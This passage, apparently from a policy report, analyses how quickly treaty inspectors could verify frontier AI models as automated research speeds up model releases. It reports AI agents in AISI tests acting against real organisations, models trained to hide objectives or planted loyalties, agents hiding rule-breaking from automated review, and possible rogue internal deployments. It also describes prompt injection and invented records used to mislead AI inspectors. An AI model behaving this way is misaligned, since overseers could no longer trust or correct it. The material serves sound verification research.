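Knowing the correct value of r would not be enough to predict the timing either, because the speed of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. The average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high because it means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, yet Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months instead of 17.

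The estimates of λ and r may be too high because the developers' computing power grew rapidly during the years in the data, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from chips. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools around a model, so the true values could be higher. The equation also breaks down if applied for long enough. With the average values, A becomes infinite after about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold point. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year, so there is little reason to trust the last part of this curve.

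### Experiments, data and tasks that need people

The calculation leaves out several things that could slow research down, including the limited supply of chips for experiments. Millions of AI researchers could end up waiting for the same machines to test their ideas. Suppose a developer can spare as much computing for experiments as it uses for one frontier training run. If a convincing test takes 1% of a frontier run, the developer gets 100 tests, however many researchers it has. Better algorithms wouldn't fix this by themselves. The developer would use them to train a better frontier model on the same chips, and a test that takes 1% of that run would use as much computing as before.

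Chan and colleagues say that the limited data available rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and AI systems might get better at it. But some methods, such as the transformer design behind most language models, only show their value at large scale. The need for large experiments seems the most serious obstacle because a developer cannot quickly remove it by adding more AI researchers.

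A shortage of data would slow progress in some fields more than others. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers already rely less on this text in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and a computer can check which ones succeed. AI research partly allows the same approach, since an AI system can change a training program and measure the result. In biology, a check may require a laboratory experiment. Inspectors might therefore face models that improve very quickly at programming and AI research but more slowly in other fields, and a test of average ability could understate the gains that matter most.

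Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI systems did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast, and adding more AI systems would not help. To speed it up further, developers would have to keep automating the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. The analysis shows that acceleration is possible in principle, but there is no good data on which tasks will remain or how much they will slow the others.

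### Training runs and repeated post-training

A frontier training run can take three months or more. If each model has to finish training before it can help design the next, a developer can complete at most four rounds a year, however fast its AI researchers work. Overlapping the runs would give inspectors more models to examine, but it would not make each round of improvement much faster, because a run that began in January could not fully benefit from a model that finished in February.

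Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much this delay limits the feedback. In his model, R measures how much a better AI system raises research productivity relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. Only gains that pass testing and reach the next system count. When R is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows, but by at most a factor of R per development cycle, however fast research becomes.

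The rate of improvement therefore depends heavily on the length of the cycle. With R at 1.2, the effect of an improvement could roughly double in a year if each cycle took three months, and grow more than a hundredfold if each took two weeks. These are upper limits, and R would probably fall as the easier ideas ran out, but the difference is large enough that a developer would want to avoid waiting for a full training run.

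The most obvious way to replace models quickly is repeated post-training. The developer has its current model write new practice tasks, along with programs that check the answers. Reinforcement learning on these tasks produces an improved model, which then helps prepare the next round. DeepSeek's updates a week apart suggest that each round can be much shorter than a new pre-training run. Researchers can use the model from each round immediately.

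More efficient training would also shorten the delay. If a developer needed a tenth of the computing to reach a given ability, a 90-day run could take nine days on the same chips. In a race, though, the developer might prefer to run for the full 90 days and get a better model. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either method can go, and they found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an automated research programme.

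The time between models could fall to weeks or less if most progress can come from post-training. If the base model soon limits those gains, inspectors would more likely see frequent small updates with a large jump every few months. A company can also deliberately lengthen the cycle. HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară* reports that Anthropic wants to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to build future ones, which would allow at most 26 successive rounds a year.

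### The case against acceleration

The best independent evidence does not show the faster progress that would be expected if automated research were already speeding itself up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index, and its data up to September 2026 show the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. The share of work that Claude led at Anthropic rose from about 1% to 26% during the same period, while the best score on the index rose at an almost constant rate.

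According to IFP, Anthropic's own tests suggest a new, higher trend since the Mythos models, whereas Epoch's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. Epoch's result deserves more weight because it compares different developers' models and Epoch has no product to sell. It could still miss a recent change, since the models released in September came from research done in earlier months, when Claude led much less of the work.

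A steady line could also mean that automation is only making up for problems getting harder. Other fields, such as computer hardware and drug development, have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. IFP accepts that even full automation of AI research might only continue the current trend. Inspectors would then see models replaced about as often as they are today, but far fewer people at the developer would understand how each model was developed.

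The technologist Ramez Naam makes a similar case in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, while scores on many public tests rose. The objection matters because public tests tend to contain short problems with clear answers, but research often involves finding out why something failed. Chan and colleagues concede that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

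In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues set a stricter standard: whether AI systems could keep accelerating progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff and computing power for training. Much of the fast progress of recent years fails this test because developers were also buying far more chips. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the necessary threshold, though those from newer systems are probably approaching it.

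These objections are strong evidence against the claim that an explosion has begun. They are weaker evidence about what would follow full automation, because the estimates of r apply to a situation no developer has reached. Burtsev also shows that a research system can pass the point of self-amplification before its progress visibly speeds up, and that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. Test scores may therefore give inspectors little warning. Inspectors would learn more by measuring how much each new model speeds up work on the next, which requires access to the developer's internal records.

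Inspectors could have trouble keeping up even if AI companies don't start releasing models faster. At its average rate from June to November, Anthropic alone would release nine or ten Fable and Opus models a year.

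## How long an inspection takes and when it falls behind

Inspectors could easily keep up with nine or ten models a year from one developer if each inspection took a week, but they would struggle if each took a year. Nobody knows how long a whole treaty inspection would take. However, AI companies have let outsiders try most of the individual steps, and several of these trials from 2025 and 2026 have dates that help estimate how long those steps take.

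Inspectors would probably first get access to the site and the model, and check that this is the model the developer actually uses. They would then test its abilities and behaviour, study its internal workings and go through the developer's records. Finally, both governments would have to accept a finding.

### Getting access to the right model

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that ran from 2011 to February 2026, let inspectors arrive on 32 hours' notice. Such short notice worked because the two sides had already agreed who the inspectors were, what equipment they could bring and what they could look at. An AI agreement could settle the same things in advance, including security clearances.

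The computers are harder to arrange. Inspectors have to run the model on machines that the inspected state trusts not to leak the weights and that the inspectors trust not to fake the results. The jointly trusted facility that Harack and colleagues propose would meet both needs, but the two states would have to build it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with Anthropic and AISI that used protected areas of Nvidia chips to keep each side's secrets from the other. So far, this method has worked only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

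States can also save time by leaving inspectors on site. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the trucks that left it. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses this as an example of how two nuclear powers watched each other. Resident inspectors at an AI developer would hardly have to wait for access after the first few months.

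Inspectors then need to confirm that they have the right model. They can compute a short code, called a hash, from a file of weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so if two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. Comparing hashes is quick, but it doesn't prove that the developer's servers are running that file. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical patterns in the answers of the inspected model and the model in use. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors verify that the developer produced the model in the way it declared, which they can't do with a hash.

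Even a perfect match covers only one model. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors correctly approve a company's best-known product but miss a riskier research model or customer version.

### Testing what the model can do

Running tests can be fast. In July 2026 AISI ran one simulated hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models and two versions of the simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some of the AI agents began acting against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, when AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within an hour. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, using software to scan the transcripts and experts to read them, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. AISI published its findings on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI,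 Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The review took about a week, and AISI was still analysing the agents' behaviour when it published. It couldn't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. It had also set up some runs incorrectly, which led the agents to believe they could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. Treaty inspectors would have to repeat runs like these. They would also need a procedure for handling a model that attacks outsiders during an inspection, since AISI responded by stopping all related tests and cutting off its staff's access to the most capable models.

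Outside testers also had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. The paper says that testers with three weeks or less can find obvious problems but usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The shortage of time matters most when a model has a new kind of ability, because inspectors may have no suitable test ready.

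The longer testers take, the more the model may change before they finish. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from the much stronger April version that Anthropic gave to its first outside users. METR's result therefore appeared a month after a better version came into use.

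Testers can publish by a model's release date if they get access early enough. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025 and published its report on release day. But a report that is on time for the public may be late for a rival government, which also cares about internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Even a report published on the day of that announcement would have come at least six weeks after the model became available internally.

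### Looking for hidden aims

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, provides the best evidence on how long it takes to find a model's hidden aim. Researchers trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting errors in the programs that grade AI answers during training, and also trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams that didn't know the aim then had three days to find it.

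Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They talked with the model, searched the training data and used tools that pick out concepts in the model's internal computations. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find the objective.

Three days is short compared with the other steps, which is encouraging. But the teams knew they were searching for a planted objective, and they could stop when they found it. A treaty inspector may be examining a model that has no hidden objective, and three days of finding nothing wouldn't prove that. The successful teams also had the kind of access that a rival would be most reluctant to give. With only four teams and one model, the result is better evidence of the value of access than of how long a real search would take.

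Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluation group Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception.

### Reading the records and agreeing on a finding

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which confidential details METR could publish.

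METR published the result on 19 May, 92 days after the exercise began. The assessment window took 28 of those days, and analysis, writing and approval took the other 64, even though all four companies had volunteered. The companies could leave the exercise without any public explanation, and METR admits that it held back some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions.

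Two rival governments would probably take longer to agree on a finding, because a negative one could end the treaty or lead to sanctions. They may also have no neutral body to settle disputes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to study 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, inspectors came from an international institution 47.4% of the time, roughly ten times as often as in two-country treaties.

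Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate for a treaty with many members, partly because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. An agreement between only the United States and China would more likely follow the older bilateral pattern. Each government would have to persuade the other that its inspectors were right, which the Reagan administration failed to do over the SS-25 missile.

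### Estimating the inspection time

Many of these steps can run at the same time, but only after inspectors have access to the right model. One group can then test its abilities while others look for hidden aims, study its internals and read the records. The groups should share what they find, because an odd entry in the training records may suggest a new test. The governments can't agree on a finding until the inspectors have produced one.

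Suppose access and identity checks take 5 days, each of the four kinds of examination takes 28 days, and writing and agreeing on the finding takes 27 days. An inspection then takes 60 days if the examinations run at the same time, or 144 days if they run one after another. More staff or AI inspectors would shorten only the examinations, so an inspection would still take at least 32 days.

Sixty days is probably an optimistic assumption. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. The lowest typically takes a few weeks, but the auditors largely take the company's word for what they cannot check, which a rival government could not do. The next takes months and still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Only the highest level would be "treaty-grade", meaning strong enough to catch a determined cheat, and it would involve continuous monitoring instead of a time-limited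 visit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered this level infeasible and thought it would become possible in late 2027 at the earliest, if large investments began soon.

### When inspectors fall behind

Let I be the inspection time, G the turnover interval and k the number of inspection teams, each working on one model at a time. A team finishes one model every I days, so k teams clear k/I models a day. The developer produces 1/G models a day. Inspectors keep up only if k/I is at least 1/G, which is the same as:

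kG ≥ I

Two teams that each take 60 days to inspect a model can keep up if a new model appears every 50 days, because they have 2 × 50 = 100 team-days for each one. If a new model appears every 10 days, they have only 2 × 10 = 20 team-days for each and fall behind. The developer would then produce about 36 models a year and the teams would inspect 12, leaving about 24 uninspected.

| Days between models | Teams needed to keep up | Uncleared models added in a year with two teams | Newer models by the time a finding arrives, with unlimited teams |
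|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | 61 | 12 |

Inspectors can go abruptly from keeping up to falling behind. Two teams can keep up with a model every 30 days indefinitely, but only if models arrive regularly and no inspection overruns. Releases actually come in bursts. For example, two OpenAI models appeared a week apart in September 2026. Inspectors therefore need more capacity than the formula gives.

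A backlog also lasts much longer than the rush that caused it. Suppose the developer produced a model every 10 days for a year and then slowed to one every 50 days. New models would still take up most of the two teams' time, so they would need another five years to clear the 24 models left uninspected from the first year. If the developer stopped producing models, the teams would still need two years.

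Inspectors with a backlog would do better to examine the newest model whenever a team becomes free. Their findings would then be recent, but at one model every 10 days they would inspect only a third of the models, and the developer could guess that any particular model would probably escape inspection.

The formula treats the rival state as one developer. Two teams could keep up with a single company that produced a top model every 38 days, Anthropic's recent average. If the rival state had three such companies, a new model would appear about every 13 days, and inspectors would need five teams.

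Money is unlikely to be the main limit on the number of teams. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a months-long audit would cost $1 million or more. At that price, inspecting 36 models a year would cost at least around $36 million, a small sum for a government worried about its security. Finding qualified people would be harder. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

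A treaty can also limit the number of inspections. New START allowed each side 18 a year. If an AI agreement copied that quota, inspectors could examine one model about every 20 days. If a developer produced one every 10 days, they would miss about half of its models, however many teams they had.

New START's quota was workable because inspectors checked a sample against a detailed list. Missiles last for decades, and a correct count at one base made the rest of the list more believable. AI inspectors could also use random samples to discourage cheating, but clearing one model doesn't show that the next one is safe.

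Adding teams lets inspections start sooner but doesn't make them shorter. With enough teams to start inspecting every model the day it appeared, each inspection would still take 60 days. If a new model appeared every 10 days, each finding would arrive six generations late, and six models would be under inspection at any time. This delay, measured in generations, is I/G, the inspection time divided by the turnover interval. The parties can reduce it only by shortening inspections or lengthening the turnover interval.

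### When a late finding is still useful

How much it matters that an inspection is late depends on how much the models have improved, not on whether it is one generation late or six. At Chan and colleagues' starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, AI software improves by about 35% in 60 days, however many models the developer finishes in that time. If progress were ten times faster, the software would become about 21 times better in 60 days, and the inspecting state could learn little about the new model's abilities from a finding about the old one.

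If inspectors find a violation, the finding is still useful even when it comes late. A model that can break into defended networks will probably have successors that can too, unless the developer has deliberately removed the skill. A late clearance may already be wrong, because a newer model may have learned to do what the inspected one could not.

The old model may also still matter after a new version arrives, because the developer may keep using it for some tasks. Under automated research, it may have written training tasks or chosen experiments for its successors. If inspectors find a hidden aim in it, they know to check the later models for the same aim, and they may be able to tell from the records which ones it influenced.

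Some findings are about the developer rather than a particular model. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors could review things that change slowly, such as security practices and safety culture, once or twice a year. They recommend a fresh review after events like a training run or a release, and continuous monitoring of the settings and tools around a model. They also want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold. This would stop governments from relying on an old clearance by mistake.

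METR's four-company report contains both kinds of finding. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies in February and March could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR expected the second conclusion to become less true within months, and it published the report two months after the assessment ended. It designed the assessment to be repeated, and *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round from August to October 2026. The information on how the companies monitored their agents probably stayed useful for longer than the estimate of what the agents could do.

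If inspectors find a violation late, the other state must also still be able to respond to it. Whether 60 days is soon enough depends on how much a state could gain from cheating during that time.

### Inspecting only what changed

Inspectors could save time by examining only how a new model differs from a predecessor they have already cleared. METR did something similar in November 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After testing GPT-5 that August, METR had judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was studying. METR then checked whether Codex-Max was incremental and found no changes to the model's design, training incentives or tools that would affect the risks.

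METR also estimated that Codex-Max could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate was in line with earlier progress, and METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement.

This was a reasonable way to use limited time, and Charnock and colleagues also suggest lighter access for minor updates. But METR relied on information from OpenAI, whose legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. A rival state would need proof that the developer had listed every change, and only complete training records that it could check would provide that proof.

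Even a complete list of changes wouldn't show what they do together. Brundage and colleagues point out that parts that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that could do little harm with a short memory and no internet access might become dangerous if given a longer memory and internet access, even if inspectors had approved each change separately.

This method can give too little attention to a change that looks small on paper, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. American regulators approved the plane as a version of an aircraft they had first certified in 1967, so their review concentrated on what was new. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor, and regulators didn't fully understand its effects. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues also cite the case as a warning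 against letting companies certify their own work.

Mistakes also accumulate. If each update has a 2% chance of containing a forbidden change that inspectors miss, then after 36 updates, or about a year at one every 10 days, there is a 52% chance that they have missed at least one. And inspectors would never look again for anything they missed in the original model.

Inspecting differences is therefore sound only for changes the inspectors can verify, and only alongside regular full inspections. This combination would still save a lot of work. If a review of the differences took 15 days and every sixth model had a full 60-day inspection instead, the average would be 22.5 days per model. At one model every 10 days, inspectors would need three teams instead of six.

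Inspectors would often have no cleared predecessor to compare a new model with. When a new model appears every 10 days and a review takes 15, they have to start each review before finishing the previous one. Any clearance would have to be provisional until they had cleared all the earlier models it was based on. If they rejected one of those, they would have to reconsider every later model they had compared with it.

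## Using AI systems as inspectors

AI systems could speed up inspection as well as research. A model that runs experiments for a developer around the clock could presumably also run tests for an inspector, and examinations that take human teams four weeks might take days. If inspectors sped up as much as developers did, they could keep up however short the turnover interval became.

This argument assumes that the inspecting system can find a violation that a government is trying to hide, that both states trust the system, and that people can act on its results without spending weeks checking them. If people had to spend weeks checking, human reading speed would still limit how fast inspections could go.

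Even if inspectors use AI systems, research may be easier to automate than inspection. A developer can let AI systems try a thousand changes and keep the one that raises a test score. An inspector looking for a model's hidden aim has no score that shows when the search is complete.

### How a sealed inspection would work

AI inspectors are attractive for secrecy as well as speed, because operators can erase what a model has read about a rival's training methods, while a human expert would remember it. Scher and Thiergart suggested that two countries could jointly design an "Evaluations Bot" to test each other's models without revealing secrets.

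"Verifiably scoped monitoring" is a procedure based on this idea. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes it for AI companies that monitor their customers' conversations. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a related post with a working prototype, extends the procedure to audits of the companies themselves and discusses its use between states.

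Suppose a treaty forbids training models to attack power grids, and inspectors want to check a developer's training records for such exercises. The two states would first choose an inspecting model with published weights, which each could test on its own for as long as it liked. They would then write a plan that specifies which records the model will read, its exact instructions and the permitted answers. Both states would sign the plan, and both would have to sign again to change it.

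The model would run in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware seals off even from the machine's owner. The chip computes a hash of the software inside and signs the hash. The signature also covers a random number from the side doing the checking, so nobody can pass off an old signature as a new one (Duddu and He, 2026, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*). Once both states confirm that the software matches the plan, the inspected state sends its records, encrypted so that only this software can read them.

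After the model has read the records, a simple program releases only one of the agreed answers, such as "breach found" or "no breach found". A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so even a dishonest model answering one question a day could leak only 365 bits a year, about as much as 45 letters of text. If the model reports a breach by mistake, the inspected state can appeal by correcting an error in the records or proposing a further question that would clear the state. The model considers the appeal inside the sealed machine.

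Finally, the operators erase the session. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes a similar rule for AI agents negotiating in sealed hardware, under which the system erases their messages if they reach no deal. The states would keep the answer and a hash of the files the model examined. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) proposes using hashes this way for secret software, so outsiders can check whether a running program is the audited one without seeing its code.

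The prototype is far from ready for use between rival states. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and nobody hostile has tried to break it. Duddu and He also found that models in sealed hardware can still reveal secrets in their answers. They trained their model to resist this and added a check that rewrites answers containing sensitive details. Yes-or-no answers mostly avoid the problem, but they give a government little evidence to act on when the model reports a breach.

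Sealed environments are also limited in how large a computation they can handle. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they currently work better for limited checks on a single AI chip than for full frontier training runs. Inspectors could probably use them to read records well before they could test a rival's largest model in them.

### Hardware that neither state controls

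Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer. They also exclude side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Rival states could not accept either simplification. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the original designs mainly guard against hostile software, while a state that hosts the machine can open it and attach probes. Anyone with the manufacturer's keys could also sign a false statement that certain software had run. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China would have to trust companies under US law.

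Gloria Z considers the biggest problem to be that outsiders cannot check what is really in a chip. Open chip designs would help, but factories would remain hard to inspect. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post, claims that Washington and Moscow never agreed on a chip design both could trust, and recommends physical inspection instead. The historical claim is hard to confirm, but the recommendation is sensible. Guards from both states could watch the machines, block unapproved connections and destroy the storage afterwards. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya has drafted a system that rivals could add to existing equipment, and has asked outside experts to find its mistakes.

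In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a data centre both sides could trust would take one to six years to develop. IFP recommends that CAISI and industry form a consortium to build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre. Until someone builds such a facility, hardware will probably limit sealed inspections more than the inspecting models' ability will.

### What automated auditors have found

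In 2025, researchers at Anthropic built AI agents to audit other models, but the field had only a handful of deliberately flawed models to test them on. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to confess to it. The behaviours include secret geopolitical loyalties, which a treaty inspector would particularly want to find.

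The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best tool. With this tool, a helper model wrote many opening passages, and the inspected model continued them as plain text, outside its usual chat format.

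In AuditBench, tools that examined the models' internal computations did worse than the best prompting tools. This is encouraging for a treaty, since a rival would probably let inspectors prompt its models more readily than access their weights. The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's 2025 exercise, in which the one human team limited to prompts failed. One possible explanation is that the other teams could search the training data, while the AuditBench agent had no tool for doing so.

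The agent's success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in about 85% of runs on the half of the models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. For the other half, which had learned from examples of the behaviour, the overall average implies a success rate of only about 31%. A state with something to hide would train its model on examples, because the behaviour would be harder to detect.

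At these rates, "no breach found" is weak evidence. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim and the agent never accuses a clean model. If the agent catches 58% of hidden aims, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to 4.5%. If it catches 31%, the probability falls only to 7.1%. Newer agents would probably do better than Haiku 4.5. But AuditBench can't be used to measure how often an agent would make false accusations, because every model in it had a planted behaviour.

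AI systems have had clearer success at repairing known faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each team of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten failures that a small open model already had, such as deception or giving in to users' false beliefs. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip and used the score to plan its next attempt. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen.

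The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures the humans worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. AI systems can clearly do this work quickly when someone has already defined the fault and built tests for it, but inspectors looking for an undisclosed aim don't have a defined fault or tests to work from.

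### Misleading the inspector

The inspected state supplies the material that the inspecting model reads, so it could hide instructions in its records to report no breach. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Because the inspecting model's weights are public, the state could test such instructions on its own copy until they worked.

*Auditor in a box* suggests approving several models as inspectors and picking one at random just before each inspection, so that any text hidden to mislead the inspector would have to work on all of them. Each state could also add a secret filter that looks for such text. The inspected state couldn't practise against the other side's filter and would have a lot to lose if it were caught.

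Invented records are harder to deal with, because even a capable model may find nothing wrong with them if they are consistent. A reader of the post proposed letting the sealed machine query the data centre directly. Human inspectors would still have to return regularly to confirm that the connection led to the real systems. Separate checks on the chips might reveal work missing from the records.

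A developer that knows about a test could also train its model to pass it. Chen and colleagues found that when agents improved a model on a single test, the gains did not carry over to others. A good score on a familiar test may therefore mean little. Inspectors can partly address this by running tests on sealed hardware without showing them to the developer.

### When the inspected model is more capable

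An inspecting model with published weights will often be weaker than a rival's best secret model, so it may miss what the stronger model does. AuditBench doesn't show how serious this problem is, because Haiku 4.5 is newer and generally more capable than the Llama 3.3 70B models it investigated. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says that in 2026 AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

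A weaker inspector has some advantages. It can question many copies of a model, write the beginning of the model's answers and compare the results with training records. It can also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering. *Monitoring monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found this more effective than watching only what models do, but warned that it could become less reliable if training changes or systems get larger. A state trying to evade inspection could make such changes deliberately.

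The parties could plant violations in increasingly capable models and record when the AI inspector starts to miss them. They would then know roughly how far the inspector could fall behind the models it examines before they had to replace it.

### Favouritism and shared faults

An inspecting model might also favour the state that built it. Both states would examine the model first, but AuditBench shows that an examiner can easily miss a hidden loyalty. The reader who commented on *Auditor in a box* suggested using five models from five countries and releasing only what a majority of them supports.

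Voting helps less than it might seem. If each of five honest models has an independent 58% chance of spotting a violation, a majority will spot it 65% of the time. If one of the five always votes "no breach", the chance falls to 44%. Each state could instead choose one inspector, and a report from either one could trigger human review. The inspecting state's model would then keep its 58% chance even if the other never reported a violation. However, the inspecting state could raise false alarms at will, or use them as a code to leak secrets one bit at a time.

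These figures also depend on the models making different mistakes. Models trained on similar text, or distilled from one another, may miss the same violations. If all five did, a vote would be no better than a single model. States should choose inspectors from different developers, check how they were trained, and test them on the same planted violations to see whether they miss the same ones.

There is little direct evidence on how much shared ancestry matters. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed the training methods and checked the code for rule-breaking. The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide a forbidden step from this automated review. That figure excludes undetected cheating, so it doesn't show that a model can safely inspect related models.

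### Renewing the inspector

As developers' models improve, the states have to replace the inspecting model and examine its successor, which could create a second backlog of models awaiting examination. Examining an inspector should be easier than examining a rival's model, because the inspector is published and both states can study it at the same time without sealed hardware. They could also keep the old inspector in use alongside the new one and investigate any case in which the two models give different results.

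Suppose the states renewed the inspector every six months. At Chan and colleagues' starting pace, AI software would become about 2.5 times better between renewals. If progress were ten times faster, the same improvement would take 18 days. A model good enough to recognise advanced cyberattacks might also be too dangerous to publish. The states would then have to examine it in a jointly guarded facility, which would take longer.

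### Which steps AI can speed up

The earlier estimate of 60 days for an inspection included 28 days of examination. If AI inspectors cut the examination to four days, they would save 24 days. The states could save almost as much time by agreeing that a "no breach" result stands unless either government objects within five days.

| Step | Human inspectors | AI inspectors | AI inspectors and a five-day limit on objections |
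|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Access and identity checks | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Examination | 28 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Writing and agreeing on the finding | 27 days | 27 days | 5 days |
| Total | 60 days | 36 days | 14 days |

The four-day figure is most plausible for searching records, repeating known tests and comparing a model with its predecessor. Looking for unknown aims could take much longer, and working faster would not make a clean result more convincing. Still, if a new model appeared every 10 days, a finding that took 14 days would arrive one generation late instead of six.

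People would still have to negotiate the plan, approve the inspecting model and guard the hardware. They could do much of this in advance and reuse a signed plan for later models, but they couldn't prepare in the same way for a reported breach. In a related proposal for monitoring how states use AI models, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a multinational committee could examine flagged material on computers cut off from outside networks. They consider a check of this kind critical because the automated classifier will make mistakes. A disputed breach would therefore probably take at least the 36 days in the middle column, and longer if the governments disagreed about the committee's findings.

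## Counting computing power to find undeclared models

AI inspectors can only examine the models that a state hands over, however fast they work. A state could declare one well-behaved model, have it cleared, and meanwhile train and use another. If inspectors came every three months, the state could start and finish a frontier training run between visits. The clearance would then do harm by reassuring the inspecting government about a model that no longer mattered.

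Weights are easy to hide, but training a model takes many specialised chips running for a long time, so inspectors can use compute accounting to look for undeclared models. They count a state's chips, estimate how much work the chips could have done since the last visit, subtract the work the state has declared, and investigate the remainder. Baker and colleagues think chips are easier to account for than the other things an AI developer needs, because data sets and algorithms take up almost no space and electricity has too many other uses.

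### The nuclear material balance

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for plutonium and uranium:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

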